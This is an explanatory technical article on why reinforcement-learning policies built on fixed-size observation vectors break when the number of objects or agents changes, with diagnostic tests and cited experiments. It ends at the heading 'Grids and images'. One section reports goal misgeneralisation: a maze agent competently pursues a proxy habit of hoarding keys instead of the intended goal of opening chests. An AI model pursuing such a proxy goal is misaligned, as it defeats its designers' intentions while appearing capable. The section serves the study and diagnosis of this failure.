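# Why reinforcement-learning policies with fixed observation encodings fail when the number of objects or agents changes

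## Policies, observations and changing counts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical score. Researchers use it to train game players, robot controllers and teams of simulated agents. The result is usually a neural network that takes a list of numbers describing its surroundings and returns an action. In many designs the list has a fixed length, with a reserved place for each object or teammate. A robot that has learned to tidy three cubes therefore fails when a fourth appears, either because the longer list does not fit the network or because the robot acts badly even though the designer left room for another cube.

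### The learning problem

An agent (the program, or the robot it controls) acts in an environment, which is everything outside it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this interaction as a loop. The agent chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps its current situation to an action. The environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal record of the situation and chooses again. The state of the environment is all the facts that affect what can happen next, and the observation is whatever part of them reaches the agent. For example, a simulated soldier who sees only nearby units observes only a small part of the state. When the agent observes the full state, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

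After each action comes a reward, a single number. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The value function V(s) is the sum that an agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the sum it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ties them together with two identities, in which E stands for an average, over the policy's actions in the first and over possible next states s′ in the second:

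V(s) = E[Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

Many training methods learn an estimate of Q alongside the policy and use it to evaluate the policy's actions. The estimate takes the same description of the scene as input, so a design that limits the policy to a fixed number of objects usually limits the estimate too.

For example, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, simulated a robot arm that pushes cubes to goals. Each action is a small displacement of the gripper in three dimensions, plus a fourth number for the gap between its fingers, which they disabled for pure pushing. With one cube, the reward was −1 at every step until the cube was close enough to its goal, and 0 from then on. With two or three cubes, they based the reward on the average distance between cubes and goals. An episode, meaning one complete attempt,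 counted as a success only if every cube reached its goal.

### From a scene to a vector

Suppose four numbers describe a robot (its gripper's position and the gap between its fingers) and six describe each cube, three for its position and three for its goal. This example omits velocities and rotations for simplicity. Each cube is an entity, meaning one object or agent in the environment with its own list of features. The number of entities of a given kind is the count, written N. Joining the robot's numbers and every cube's features end to end in a fixed order gives the concatenated input. Its length is 4 + 6N, so three cubes give 22 inputs and six give 40. Cube 1 always fills positions 5 to 10, cube 2 fills positions 11 to 16, and so on. Each of these reserved stretches is a slot. An input like this, with a constant length and a constant meaning at each position, is a fixed observation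 encoding.

Real tasks need longer lists of inputs. The parameter counts that Zhou and colleagues give for their networks imply 10 inputs for the robot and 19 for each cube and its goal, which makes 67 for three cubes and 124 for six.

The default network for such a list is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. After a few layers, the last one outputs the action. Every matrix has a fixed size. A first layer with 256 outputs, the width that Zhou and colleagues used, needs 256 × 22 = 5,632 weights for three cubes and 256 × 40 = 10,240 for six. A network trained on three cubes lacks the other 4,608 weights, so it cannot process the six-cube vector.

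Designers commonly work around this with zero padding. They choose a maximum count, say six cubes, build the network for 40 inputs, and fill the slots of absent cubes with zeros. In a three-cube scene, the last 18 inputs are then zero. Designers can also add a mask, a set of flags that marks which slots or actions to ignore. The padding has to be in place during training, as Zhou and colleagues note, so designers must decide in advance the largest count the policy will ever meet. Padding lets the network accept a six-cube input, but it does not guarantee that the policy will act sensibly on it.

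The order of concatenation also matters. Zhou and colleagues put the robot first, then all the cubes, then all the goals. In the small example with three cubes, this layout puts the first cube's goal at positions 14 to 16. With six cubes and no padding, those positions hold the fourth cube's location. Keeping each cube next to its own goal avoids the shift, as does padding the cube and goal sections to the largest count.

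Some features are categories rather than quantities, and these usually get a one-hot code, a vector with a single 1 that marks which of a fixed list of categories applies. If the table holds cubes and switches, a cube might be coded as (1, 0) and a switch as (0, 1). Zhou and colleagues had only these two types, so they needed just one extra bit. A switch has fewer features than a cube, so they padded its feature list with zeros to the same length.

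Identity is another category. In *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to move one particular cube out of several. They gave every cube an identifier and repeated the chosen cube's identifier in the goal. If a designer writes such identifiers as one-hot codes, the encoding depends on the number of cubes in a second way, because each code needs one place per cube. In the running example, each cube would then take 6 + N numbers, and the input would grow from 31 numbers at three cubes to 76 at six. A type code avoids this problem as long as no new type appears.

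### The order of the list

Swapping cube 1 and cube 2 in the input, along with their goals, doesn't change the physical scene, but the MLP receives a different vector and may return a different action. The same scene can be listed in 6 orders with three cubes and 720 with six. A function is permutation invariant if its output doesn't depend on the order of the entities.

Zhou and colleagues proved that optimal behaviour does not depend on the order in which objects are listed if the reward and the physics do not depend on it. Their proof uses value iteration, which starts with a Q-function of zero everywhere and repeatedly replaces each Q(s, a) with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. The zero function does not depend on the order. If one round's estimate does not depend on it, neither does the next, because the reward and the physics do not. The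 estimates converge to the optimal Q-function, which is therefore also invariant to the order.

The paper also claims that every optimal policy is invariant to the order in which the cubes are listed, which is slightly too strong. If two cubes are equally good to push first, a policy that always starts with the one listed first is optimal but depends on the order. At least one optimal policy is still invariant, which is enough to justify building invariance into a network. This holds even if the cubes differ, because weight, colour or type can be included in each cube's features and move with it through the list.

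Permutation invariance does not guarantee that a policy can accept a variable number of objects. A program that sorts three cubes by distance from the gripper and passes the sorted list to an MLP is permutation-invariant, except when distances tie, but it still accepts exactly three cubes. Set encoders, which are networks that accept any number of entities in any order, have both properties.

### What a change in the count changes

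An extra object may be irrelevant to the task. Mambelli and colleagues had a simulated three-fingered robot move one of three identical cubes, picked at random in each episode, to a target. The other two were distractors, objects that play no part in the goal. Adding two more distractors leaves the solution essentially unchanged, and the policy only has to ignore them.

In the pushing task every cube has a goal, so each extra cube adds work. Zhou and colleagues allowed 50 time steps per cube, so an episode can last up to 150 steps with three cubes and 300 with six. The policy may also have to choose the order in which it moves the cubes. They give the example of a robot arranging chess pieces. The job splits into 32 sub-goals, but a piece cannot go to its square while another piece stands there.

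Teammates and opponents make their own decisions. An extra teammate lengthens what each agent observes and also multiplies the joint actions. If every agent has five moves, three agents have 125 combinations and six have 15,625. A division of labour that suits three agents may be wrong for six. An extra opponent makes the fight harder and can also add an available action, since attacking each enemy is a separate action.

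Developers usually check for all of this with a zero-shot test, in which they run the trained policy, without further training, in conditions it did not meet during training. Count generalisation means performing well in such a test at counts not seen in training. Extrapolation is count generalisation beyond the largest training count. For a policy trained on two, three and five cubes, four is an unseen count within the training range, while six requires extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues trained on three cubes and tested on one to six, so their tests with four, five and six cubes were extrapolation.

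Mambelli and colleagues gave practical reasons for training on a small, fixed number of objects. The experience an MLP needed grew exponentially with the number of cubes and was already infeasible to collect at about six. On a real robot, the machinery that resets the scene between episodes would also have to handle a varying number of objects.

Removing objects can affect a policy differently from adding them. When Zhou and colleagues trained an MLP to flip three switches, it did reasonably well with one or two and failed completely with more than three. But having fewer objects can also hurt performance. In the same experiments, policies built on attention (a weighted average over entities, with weights that the network computes from the entities themselves) did poorly when only one entity was present. The attention-based policy that Mambelli and colleagues trained with two distractors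 could not solve the task with none, although that looks like the easiest case.

Adding objects changes both the length of the input and the situations that arise. Three cubes form 3 pairs that might collide or block each other, and six form 15. Mambelli and colleagues found that in a crowded arena the chosen cube often sat wedged between two distractors, where the fingers could not grasp it. This cannot happen with fewer than three cubes, whatever the encoding.

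Zhou and colleagues turned off collisions between cubes in their main pushing tests to make training easier, so adding cubes enlarged the input without adding collisions. When they turned collisions back on, success rates fell by about 15% for all the methods they compared. Extrapolation results from a task where objects pass through one another are therefore weaker evidence of how a policy would perform on a real table.

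Something similar happened in a much older experiment without a neural network. In *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) computed a plan for three footmen against three enemies in Freecraft, an open-source version of the strategy game Warcraft. Without any new planning, the plan beat the game's own strategy at four against four, then lost a close battle at five against five. The method accepted the extra units without difficulty. They attributed the loss to the enemies' positions, which matter more as the numbers grow and which their model left out.

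### Objects and relations before deep networks

Describing a state by its objects and their relations is an older idea than deep reinforcement learning. Relational reinforcement learning, which took shape around 2001, combined reinforcement learning with inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples. It expressed states, actions and Q-functions in a logical language instead of as positions in a vector. An early test problem was the blocks world, where an agent rearranges stacks of blocks without knowing beforehand what its actions do. A rule about "a block with nothing on top of it" applies to any such block, so it still makes sense when blocks are added, and an agent could apply what it had learned on simple problems to more complex ones. Mambelli and colleagues place their own cube problem in this tradition.

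Related work defined the decision process in terms of objects. Guestrin and colleagues sorted objects into classes, such as footman, enemy and peasant, and gave each class a single value function. The value of a scene was the sum of these functions over the objects present, so a new unit added a term to the sum but no new parameters. In a second Freecraft task, they planned with two peasants and two footmen and then played with nine peasants and three footmen, which increased the number of joint state-action pairs from about 10⁶ to more than 10¹³. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, let relations between objects, such as a taxi touching a wall to its north, determine what an action does. Their learner needed 529 steps to master a small grid where a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger, and 821 on a grid with more than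 fourteen times as many states. A learner that used state variables without objects went from 1,676 steps to 19,866. Both learners started from scratch on the larger grid, so the comparison measures learning speed, not zero-shot transfer. In both lines of work, a person had to supply the basic classes, attributes and relations, and the algorithm of Diuk and colleagues also required a deterministic environment. Deep networks removed much of this manual work, but an MLP on a concatenated input lost the ability to handle added objects.

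## Finding out why a policy breaks when the count changes

A policy that handles three cubes and fails with four may be failing for any of six reasons, and a fix for one can be useless for another. For example, a better encoder does not help if the policy learned the wrong goal, and a network that cannot accept the longer input will still fail after extra training. The causes below are ordered roughly by how much work they take to check, starting with the least. The first can be checked without running the policy, while the last may require a new round of training.

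Every test needs a reference score at the new count. Six cubes take longer to move than three, so a fixed time limit can lower the success rate of a sound policy. A scripted solution, or a policy trained from scratch at the new count, shows what is achievable. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) trained four simulated agents to collect objects on a grid, then copied one agent's network to every member of a new team. They compared the new team with one trained at its own size. Teams of three and five did as well as that reference or slightly worse. For six and eight agents, where training a reference team would have taken a lot of computation, they mapped where each agent collected objects. The maps show that the agents kept to the regions a manager had assigned, but not how many more objects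 a team trained at that size would have collected.

### The input no longer fits the network

In the running example, a network built for three cubes has no weights for the extra inputs of a fourth, so the program gives an error message on the first step, before the robot moves. You can test for this problem by building the input at two different counts and comparing the lengths.

The count can enter an input in less obvious places than the list of cubes and their identifiers, such as a map with one layer per agent. In the design that Takahagi and colleagues started from, each agent read a small grid centred on itself, with one layer for every agent, one for obstacles and one for objects. Four agents gave six layers and five gave seven, so every change of team size required complete retraining. Training took many episodes because a manager could give each agent one of five region instructions,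 which makes 5ᴺ combinations for N agents. To meet every combination at least once with 99% probability, a team needs at least 6,894 episodes with four agents, 39,517 with five and about 6.8 million with eight. Their new version put all other agents into a single layer, so the grid had three layers at any team size. They note that a matching input shape does not guarantee coordination at another team size, so they tested each size.

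In some programs, the mismatch raises no error. A wrapper may cut the list to the expected length, so the policy never receives the fourth cube. A layout that lists all cubes before all goals can also pass a length check even though its positions have changed meaning. Printing one labelled input at each count and checking that every position holds the same quantity in both inputs catches these cases too.

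### Weights that training never touched

Zero padding removes the length error, and it often introduces a quieter one. The reason lies in how training changes a weight. A unit in the first layer computes

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

and passes h through a simple nonlinear function. Let L be the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and let δ = ∂L/∂h be the rate at which the loss changes with h. By the chain rule, the gradient for the third weight is

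∂L/∂w₃ = δ · x₃

Training averages this product over a batch of examples. If x₃ was zero in every example, every product is zero, whatever δ was, so gradient descent leaves w₃ unchanged. The optimiser Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so its step is also zero. After millions of steps, w₃ still has its random initial value.

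Suppose each cube contributes a single input and one unit has ended training as

h = 0.1·x₁ − 0.2·x₂ + 0.8·x₃

where 0.8 is the untouched initial weight. With two cubes present, x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so h = −0.1. Under the common ReLU function, which outputs h when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the unit is off. A third cube at x₃ = 1 moves h to 0.7 and switches the unit on. The later layers adjusted their weights while this unit was off in such scenes, so they now receive a signal that means nothing.

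The same thing happens at full scale. Padding the three-cube network's input to six cubes adds the 4,608 missing first-layer weights, but training on three cubes leaves them all at their random starting values. If those values are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the new inputs add a random term to each first-layer unit, with variance σ² times the sum of the squared new inputs. The disturbance therefore grows with the number of new cubes and the numerical size of their features. Positions in millimetres produce a random term a thousand times as large as the same positions in metres.

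The typical symptom is erratic behaviour as soon as the slot fills, even if the new cube is far away and irrelevant. The behaviour also differs between training runs, because each run starts from different random weights. Three checks can confirm the cause:

- Record the largest absolute value that each input took during training, and compare the weights of any input that stayed at zero with the network's first saved copy. Without weight decay, the two sets should be identical.
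- Keep three cubes in the scene, but move one of them from slot 2 to slot 5 of the input. The scene and the count have not changed, so a sudden failure points to the weights of slot 5. As a control, swap cubes between slots 1 and 2, which training did fill.
- Set all the never-used columns to zero and run the policy with four cubes again. If the erratic behaviour disappears, the random weights caused it.

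The last check borrows a technique from OpenAI's work on a program that played the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how the developers kept adding inputs to a network, such as timers for game events, during ten months of training. Random weights on a new input would have added noise to the model and made it play badly, so the developers extended the weight matrix W to [W 0], with zeros in the new columns. This left every output unchanged, and further training could then move the zeros to useful values.

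Without further training, zeroed columns only hide the new cube from the policy. The policy should handle the first three cubes roughly as before, unless it bumps into the fourth, which it will not deliver. Whole-task success, the share of episodes in which every object reaches its goal, stays at zero either way, so the check needs a finer measure, such as the number of cubes delivered.

Weight decay changes the symptom because it shrinks every weight a little at every step, even a weight with no gradient. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for AdamW, a version of Adam with built-in decay. Each step multiplies an untouched weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.01, a million steps multiply it by about 0.05. The untouched weight of 0.8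 becomes 0.04, so the third cube moves h only from −0.1 to −0.06. The unit stays off, and the policy ignores the new cube instead of reacting wildly to it.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect in language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a row of learned weights for each one. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot code by a matrix, so a token that never occurs in training is an input that is always zero. In the model OLMoE-1B-7B, they found 251 rows with lengths near zero, all for tokens that did not occur in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. All but one of these rows had shrunk to lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, while the rows for tokens in the sample had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. Without weight decay, rows for unseen tokens stay near their initial scale. The arithmetic of an always-zero input is the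 same in reinforcement-learning policies.

How a program implements weight decay also matters. Some programs add a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, so Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) explains that weights with small typical gradients then shrink relatively more than others. If a weight gets no other gradient, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient to steps of roughly the learning rate, so a weight of 0.8 shrinks almost to zero within several thousand steps at η = 0.0003. Anyone diagnosing a padded policy should check the optimiser's settings before interpreting the policy's behaviour.

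Filling empty slots with −1 instead of 0 gives their weights a gradient, but if x₃ is always −1, its contribution to h is the constant −w₃, which the offset b could also supply. Training then adjusts only the difference b − w₃, and the network doesn't learn how h should respond when x₃ varies. The choice of filler matters less when the slots hold real entities during part of training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026) trained teams of simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. Their comparison MLP, trained on a range of team sizes with empty slots filled with −1, learned the task, but more slowly than a network that used masks to exclude the empty slots.

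### Categories and identities that never appeared

The same derivation applies to any one-hot category that never appeared in training. If a code has slots for cubes, switches and balls but the policy trains only with cubes and switches, the first ball at test time adds an untrained random weight to the input of every first-layer unit. Likewise, if the code has room for six agents but only three took part in training, agent 4 activates a column of weights that training never changed. When the code has room for only three, there is no column for agent 4, and the input no longer fits the network.

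Designers often append such a number to each agent's observation so that agents that share one network can still behave differently. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) includes such a method as a baseline and describes it as unable to generalise to unseen robots. This limitation comes from how the input is built, regardless of the task.

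If an agent's number causes the failure, a team of four fails, and so does a team of three in which one agent is numbered 4. The test is to change only the agent's number while keeping the scene and the count fixed. If the fourth agent fails as number 4 but works well as number 2, the number is the cause. However, two agents with the same number and nearly the same observations will choose nearly the same action, so they may collide or chase the same target. To avoid this, it is better to renumber an agent that starts far from the original number 2, or to remove the original number 2 from the team during the test.

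An unused column does not prove that the policy will misbehave. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens that language models had rarely or never met in training, which can cause hallucinations or garbled output. In models that store their input weights separately, they looked for unusually short rows, because an untrained row either decays towards zero or keeps its starting value, which is usually low. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that lead a model to repeat an ordinary token. Typically, between 5% and 50% of these candidates failed, depending on the model, meaning that the model gave the token less than a 1% chance of coming next. Some candidates were merely rare, so the figures do not measure how often a completely untrained input causes trouble. But they show that searching the weights only identifies candidates, and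 a behavioural test is needed to confirm them.

### Every ordering is a new input

An MLP has separate weights for each input slot, even the slots that training used regularly, so what it learns about a cube in slot 1 does not automatically transfer to the same cube in slot 2. In *Learning to Manipulate Object Collections Using Grounded State Representations*, Wilson and Hermans (2019) trained a robot to push collections of 1 to 20 objects. They considered a padded MLP for reading the objects' positions and pointed out that it treats every ordering of the same objects as a different input. A set of n objects has n! orderings, which is 6 for three objects and 3,628,800 for ten. In the worst case, the network needs exponentially many training examples.

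*Exchangeable Input Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Mern, Sadigh and Kochenderfer, 2020) calculates how many redundant inputs result from listing objects in order. If each of m objects can be in any of n states and no two share a state, there are n!/(n − m)! ordered lists. Ignoring the order divides this by m!. For example, three objects on ten possible positions make 720 lists but only 120 different scenes. These formulas count possible inputs and do not predict training time, because a network interpolates between examples and random starting positions automatically expose it to many orderings.

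The symptom is that training slows sharply or stalls as the count rises, or that the policy works only when the simulator lists the objects in its usual order. The second problem can stay hidden for a long time, for example until a camera system that lists cubes by colour replaces a simulator that always lists the nearest cube first.

Shuffling the slots tests whether the policy depends on their order. The tester writes one scene, at a count from training, in every order (or in a random sample of orders if there are more than a few cubes), keeping each cube's goal and identifier with it, and compares the policy's actions. A different action is only a warning, since an optimal policy may break ties by position in the list. The deciding test is to run full episodes with a fixed shuffle at a count from training. If the success rate falls, the policy depends on the order. If it holds, order is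 unlikely to explain a failure at the next count up, provided that training used all the slots.

Mern and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison. In their first task, a simulated agent moved around a flat world with two to five pieces of food. It gained 1 point for reaching a piece, which ended the episode, and lost 0.05 points for each time step before that, so the best behaviour was to walk to the nearest piece. They trained two versions of the agent with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. One version read a concatenated vector in which each piece kept the same position in the vector throughout training. The other used one small network to turn each piece's features into a vector and another to weight it, then added up the weighted vectors, so the order of the pieces made no difference.

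With the concatenated vector, PPO failed to solve the task with more than two pieces of food within 1,000 rounds of training (about a million time steps). With the order-independent input, it solved every case up to five. A second task added one piece of poison for each piece of food, and touching poison cost 1 point and ended the episode. The concatenated version failed beyond two pieces of food (four objects), while the order-independent version scaled to ten objects. Mern and colleagues also tested a vehicle that had to protect a convoy from attackers who appeared at random times, so the number of objects varied. The concatenated version learned nothing useful in 20 million time steps, while the order-independent version came within one standard deviation of the optimal score in 6 million.

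The experiment is strong evidence about learning but much weaker evidence about generalising to new counts. In the two food tasks, Mern and colleagues trained a separate policy for each count, so the concatenated version failed at counts it had trained on. The number of possible orderings doesn't fully explain the result. It rises only from 2 to 6 when a third piece of food is added, yet the concatenated version solved the task with two pieces and failed with three. The order-independent version also had extra layers that process each object with the same weights, and this weight sharing may have helped as much as the order-independence did. That version learned slightly more slowly when there were few objects.

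In a later study, Lamenza and colleagues (2026) trained a padded MLP that did learn, with up to 12 sensors and 7 teammates in each drone's input. A concatenated input therefore does not always prevent learning at moderate counts, although it slowed training here too. Because an optimal policy can ignore the order of the entities in its input, there is a mathematical case for removing that order where possible, but a shuffling test shows whether a particular policy needs the change.

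### Denser scenes and larger sums

A policy can pass all the tests so far and still fail at a new count. Suppose training filled every slot and gave each the same sensible weight, so a unit computes h = 0.3 × (number of cubes nearby) − 1. The unit is off with three cubes (h = −0.1) and on with four (h = 0.2). All the weights are trained, but with four cubes the sum is in a range that never occurred in training, and the layers above may respond badly.

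The same problem affects networks designed for any number of entities. If each entity contributes a value with mean μ and variance σ², the sum over N independent entities has mean Nμ and variance Nσ², so going from three entities to nine triples both. An average keeps the mean at μ, but its variance is σ²/N, so with more entities it varies less than it did in training. In their robot task, Mambelli and colleagues' standard design added up one vector per object and then applied layer normalisation, which rescales the result to a fixed mean and spread. When they used an average instead, the policy still learned the task with the training number of cubes but got worse as they added more. They suspected the changing variance was the cause but did not test this separately.

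Adding objects changes the encoding and also crowds the physical scene, so a plain test at a higher count can't show which change caused a failure. Adding one distant distractor isolates the effect of the encoding, because it changes the length of the list, the sums and the averages but blocks nothing and adds no work. In a task where every cube has a goal, an extra cube that already sits on its goal can be used the same way.

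If success drops with the distant distractor, the encoding does not cope with the new count. If success holds, the next step is to move the distractor next to the cube the robot has to grasp. A drop that appears only then suggests that crowding is the cause. In a simulator, turning off collisions between objects gives a second check, because it removes the blocking and leaves the input almost unchanged. The distractor must stay within the range of positions that occurred in training, because unusual coordinates might cause the failure on their own.

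Mambelli and colleagues expected crowding to matter a great deal, so they trained with two distractors to let the policy sometimes encounter a wedged cube. To check whether this was necessary, they also trained policies with zero, one and three distractors. One of their networks, which compared each object only with the goal, worked with every number of distractors they tested after training with just one, even though it had never encountered a wedged cube in training. Their attention-based policies did best at exactly the count they had trained on and got worse with more or fewer distractors. Both kinds of policy faced equally crowded scenes, so most of the attention-based policies' loss in performance must have come from the network rather than the crowding.

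### A habit that depended on the training ratio

The last cause is a policy that perceives the new scene correctly and acts skilfully but pursues something other than what the designer wanted. This failure has nothing to do with the input format. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

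One of their experiments depends directly on object counts. An agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. It picked up any key it touched and opened a chest by reaching it with a key, which used up the key. Only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless.

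In the test mazes, the agent made a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward and gained it nothing. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned behavior as collecting as many keys as possible and occasionally visiting a chest. In training, this behavior worked almost as well as pursuing the intended goal, and it may have been easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

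The agent read the screen as pixels, so slots, padding or agent numbers could not have caused the failure. Permutation invariance would not have helped either, because the same habit would produce the same detour in a network that reads a list of keys and chests. Part of the failure does look perceptual, though. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them, apparently confused by an unusually long row of keys.

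*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later changed the ratio of keys to chests while keeping the total at 13. It rebuilt the task on a grid with yes-or-no layers, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in test mazes. Standard training on randomly generated mazes still produced the key-collecting habit unless about 10% of the training mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. In another of the paper's tasks, where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

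Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved why rare exceptions may not be enough to prevent the habit. Scale rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training mazes that are exceptions, meaning that the habit and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. A policy that always follows the habit loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce a policy that follows the habit. With 1% exceptions, following the habit lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, which is easy to miss on a training curve. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that a given network will learn the habit.

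A policy that behaves competently but scores poorly may be following a learned habit that no longer matches the task. This can be tested by keeping the total count fixed, changing only the mixture, as in the 13-object mazes, and then also scoring the same episodes by the suspected habit, for example by keys collected. A low true score with a high habit score identifies the habit as the cause. If both scores are low, the policy lacks the capability, and the earlier tests apply. Retraining the same network with a share of mazes in the new mixture can confirm the diagnosis. If that fixes the problem, the encoding was adequate.

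Habits of this kind can look like an encoding fault. A cube-pushing policy trained only on three cubes could learn to withdraw the gripper whenever three cubes are on their goals. Given four cubes, it would deliver three and stop, as it would if it ignored the fourth slot. Putting the cubes in different slots distinguishes the two causes. If the policy always leaves the cube in slot 4, the fault is in the weights for that slot. If it leaves whichever cube it would have reached last, it has learned to stop at three.

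## Keeping the input size fixed: padding, nearest objects, grids and local views

If tests show that the encoding caused a failure, the smallest repair is to change the input and keep the network. A designer can keep the input vector the same length when the number of objects changes by reserving room for the largest expected count, listing only the nearest few objects, or drawing all or part of the scene on a grid. Each method prevents the length error but sets another limit, such as the largest count, the number of objects in view or the size of the map.

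### Padding with a mask

Padding works only if training fills the extra slots, since weights on inputs that are always zero stay untrained. A designer who leaves room for six cubes therefore picks a new number of cubes, from one to six, for each training episode. The zeros in an empty slot are ambiguous, because a cube at the centre of the table with its goal in the same place is also encoded as six zeros. Adding a flag to each slot, 1 if a cube is present and 0 if not, removes the ambiguity and lengthens the input from 40 to 46 numbers.

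The assignment of cubes to slots matters too. If cubes always fill the slots in order, slot 1 holds a cube in every episode and slot 6 in only one episode out of six. Random assignment evens this out, so each slot holds a cube in 58% of episodes (an average of 3.5 cubes over six slots). It also adds redundancy, because three cubes can be arranged in six slots in 120 ways, compared with 6 ways in three slots.

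An MLP reads the flags as ordinary inputs and has to learn what they mean. A mask on the output can be exact. Many policies compute a score z for each action and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Setting the score of an impossible action, such as picking up an absent cube, to minus infinity gives it a probability of exactly zero.

Lamenza and colleagues trained a padded MLP on a range of team sizes and showed that padding can work at moderate counts, though the network learned slowly. Wilson and Hermans trained several networks to compress a scene into 128 numbers and then predict the positions of cubes from those numbers. With ten cubes, an MLP that read the list of positions located the cluster well but could not place individual cubes precisely. A network that treated the cubes as a set placed them most precisely.

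If the observation is padded to hold six cubes, success may decline gradually as the count rises to six, but a seventh cube has no slot. A designer can reserve more slots, but training then has to include scenes with that many objects, which Mambelli and colleagues found infeasible for an MLP already at about six cubes.

### The k nearest objects

The nearest-k rule sorts the other objects by their distance from the agent and lists the features of the first k. With k = 3, the cube robot always receives 4 + 18 = 22 inputs, whether the table holds three cubes or thirty. Scenes with fewer than k objects still need padding. Sorting also makes the policy permutation-invariant, except when two objects are equally far away.

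Observing only the nearest objects suits swarms, where close neighbours usually matter most. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each simulated animal fled from a predator while observing the distance, direction and orientation of its n nearest neighbours. According to the paper, this lets both the number of animals and the size of the space grow without breaking the policy. *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that information about the nearest neighbour was enough for simulated four-rotor drones to avoid collisions.

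A policy can still behave badly when its input size stays fixed. In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared several networks on a swarm of eight simulated drones, each observing six of the other seven. An MLP that read the six neighbours as a concatenated input failed to avoid collisions in most scenarios, although the number of drones never changed. A network that weighted the neighbours by attention did best at both reaching its goals and avoiding collisions. Their example of 16 drones in a dense formation is not a zero-shot result, because they had fine-tuned the policy, meaning trained it further.

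Keeping only the k nearest objects fails when the policy needs to act on an object outside that set. Suppose k = 3 and the gripper rests near three delivered cubes, 5, 8 and 10 cm away, while a fourth cube, 30 cm away, has not reached its goal. The input shows three cubes on their goals, as at the end of a training episode, so the policy stops. Since nothing moves, the distances never change, and the fourth cube never enters the input. Leaving delivered cubes out of the ranking would solve this case.

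Selecting the k nearest objects can also leave out a fast-approaching one until it is close. Two drones hover 1.0 and 1.2 m away while a third flies in from 3 m at 2 m/s. With k = 2, the third drone enters the input only after 0.9 seconds, when it is closer than 1.2 m, which leaves 0.6 seconds before contact. Ranking by time to contact would put it first from the start. *K-nearest Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative Tasks* (2022) leaves the distance measure to the designer. For vehicles, it might be travel distance, and for machines on a production line, the time a product takes to move between them.

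Neighbour lists also need not be mutual. A drone at the edge of a tight cluster may list the cluster's drones as neighbours while none of them list it, so only the outer drone can dodge. If a group consists of an agent and its k nearest neighbours, the 2022 paper proves that N agents form at least N/(k + 1) groups, rounded up, and at most N. Thirteen agents with k = 4 can therefore form anywhere from 3 to 13 overlapping groups, depending on their positions.

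Objects can also swap slots when their order by distance changes. Suppose one drone is 1.00 m to the left of the observing drone and another is 1.02 m to the right. Slot 1 holds the relative position −1.00 and slot 2 holds +1.02. After the observing drone drifts 2 cm to the right, slot 1 holds +1.00 and slot 2 holds −1.02, so a 2 cm movement has changed each slot by about 2 m. A policy that steers away from the object in slot 1 now reverses its command, and the drone drifts back until the slots swap and the command reverses again. With a control step of 0.02 seconds, the command could reverse up to 50 times per second.

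If swaps in the sorted order cause jerky control, a recording will show large changes of action at the steps where the order changed. To check whether k, the number of objects in the list, is too small, a tester can move one important object from just inside the list to just outside it and compare success rates.

### Grids and images

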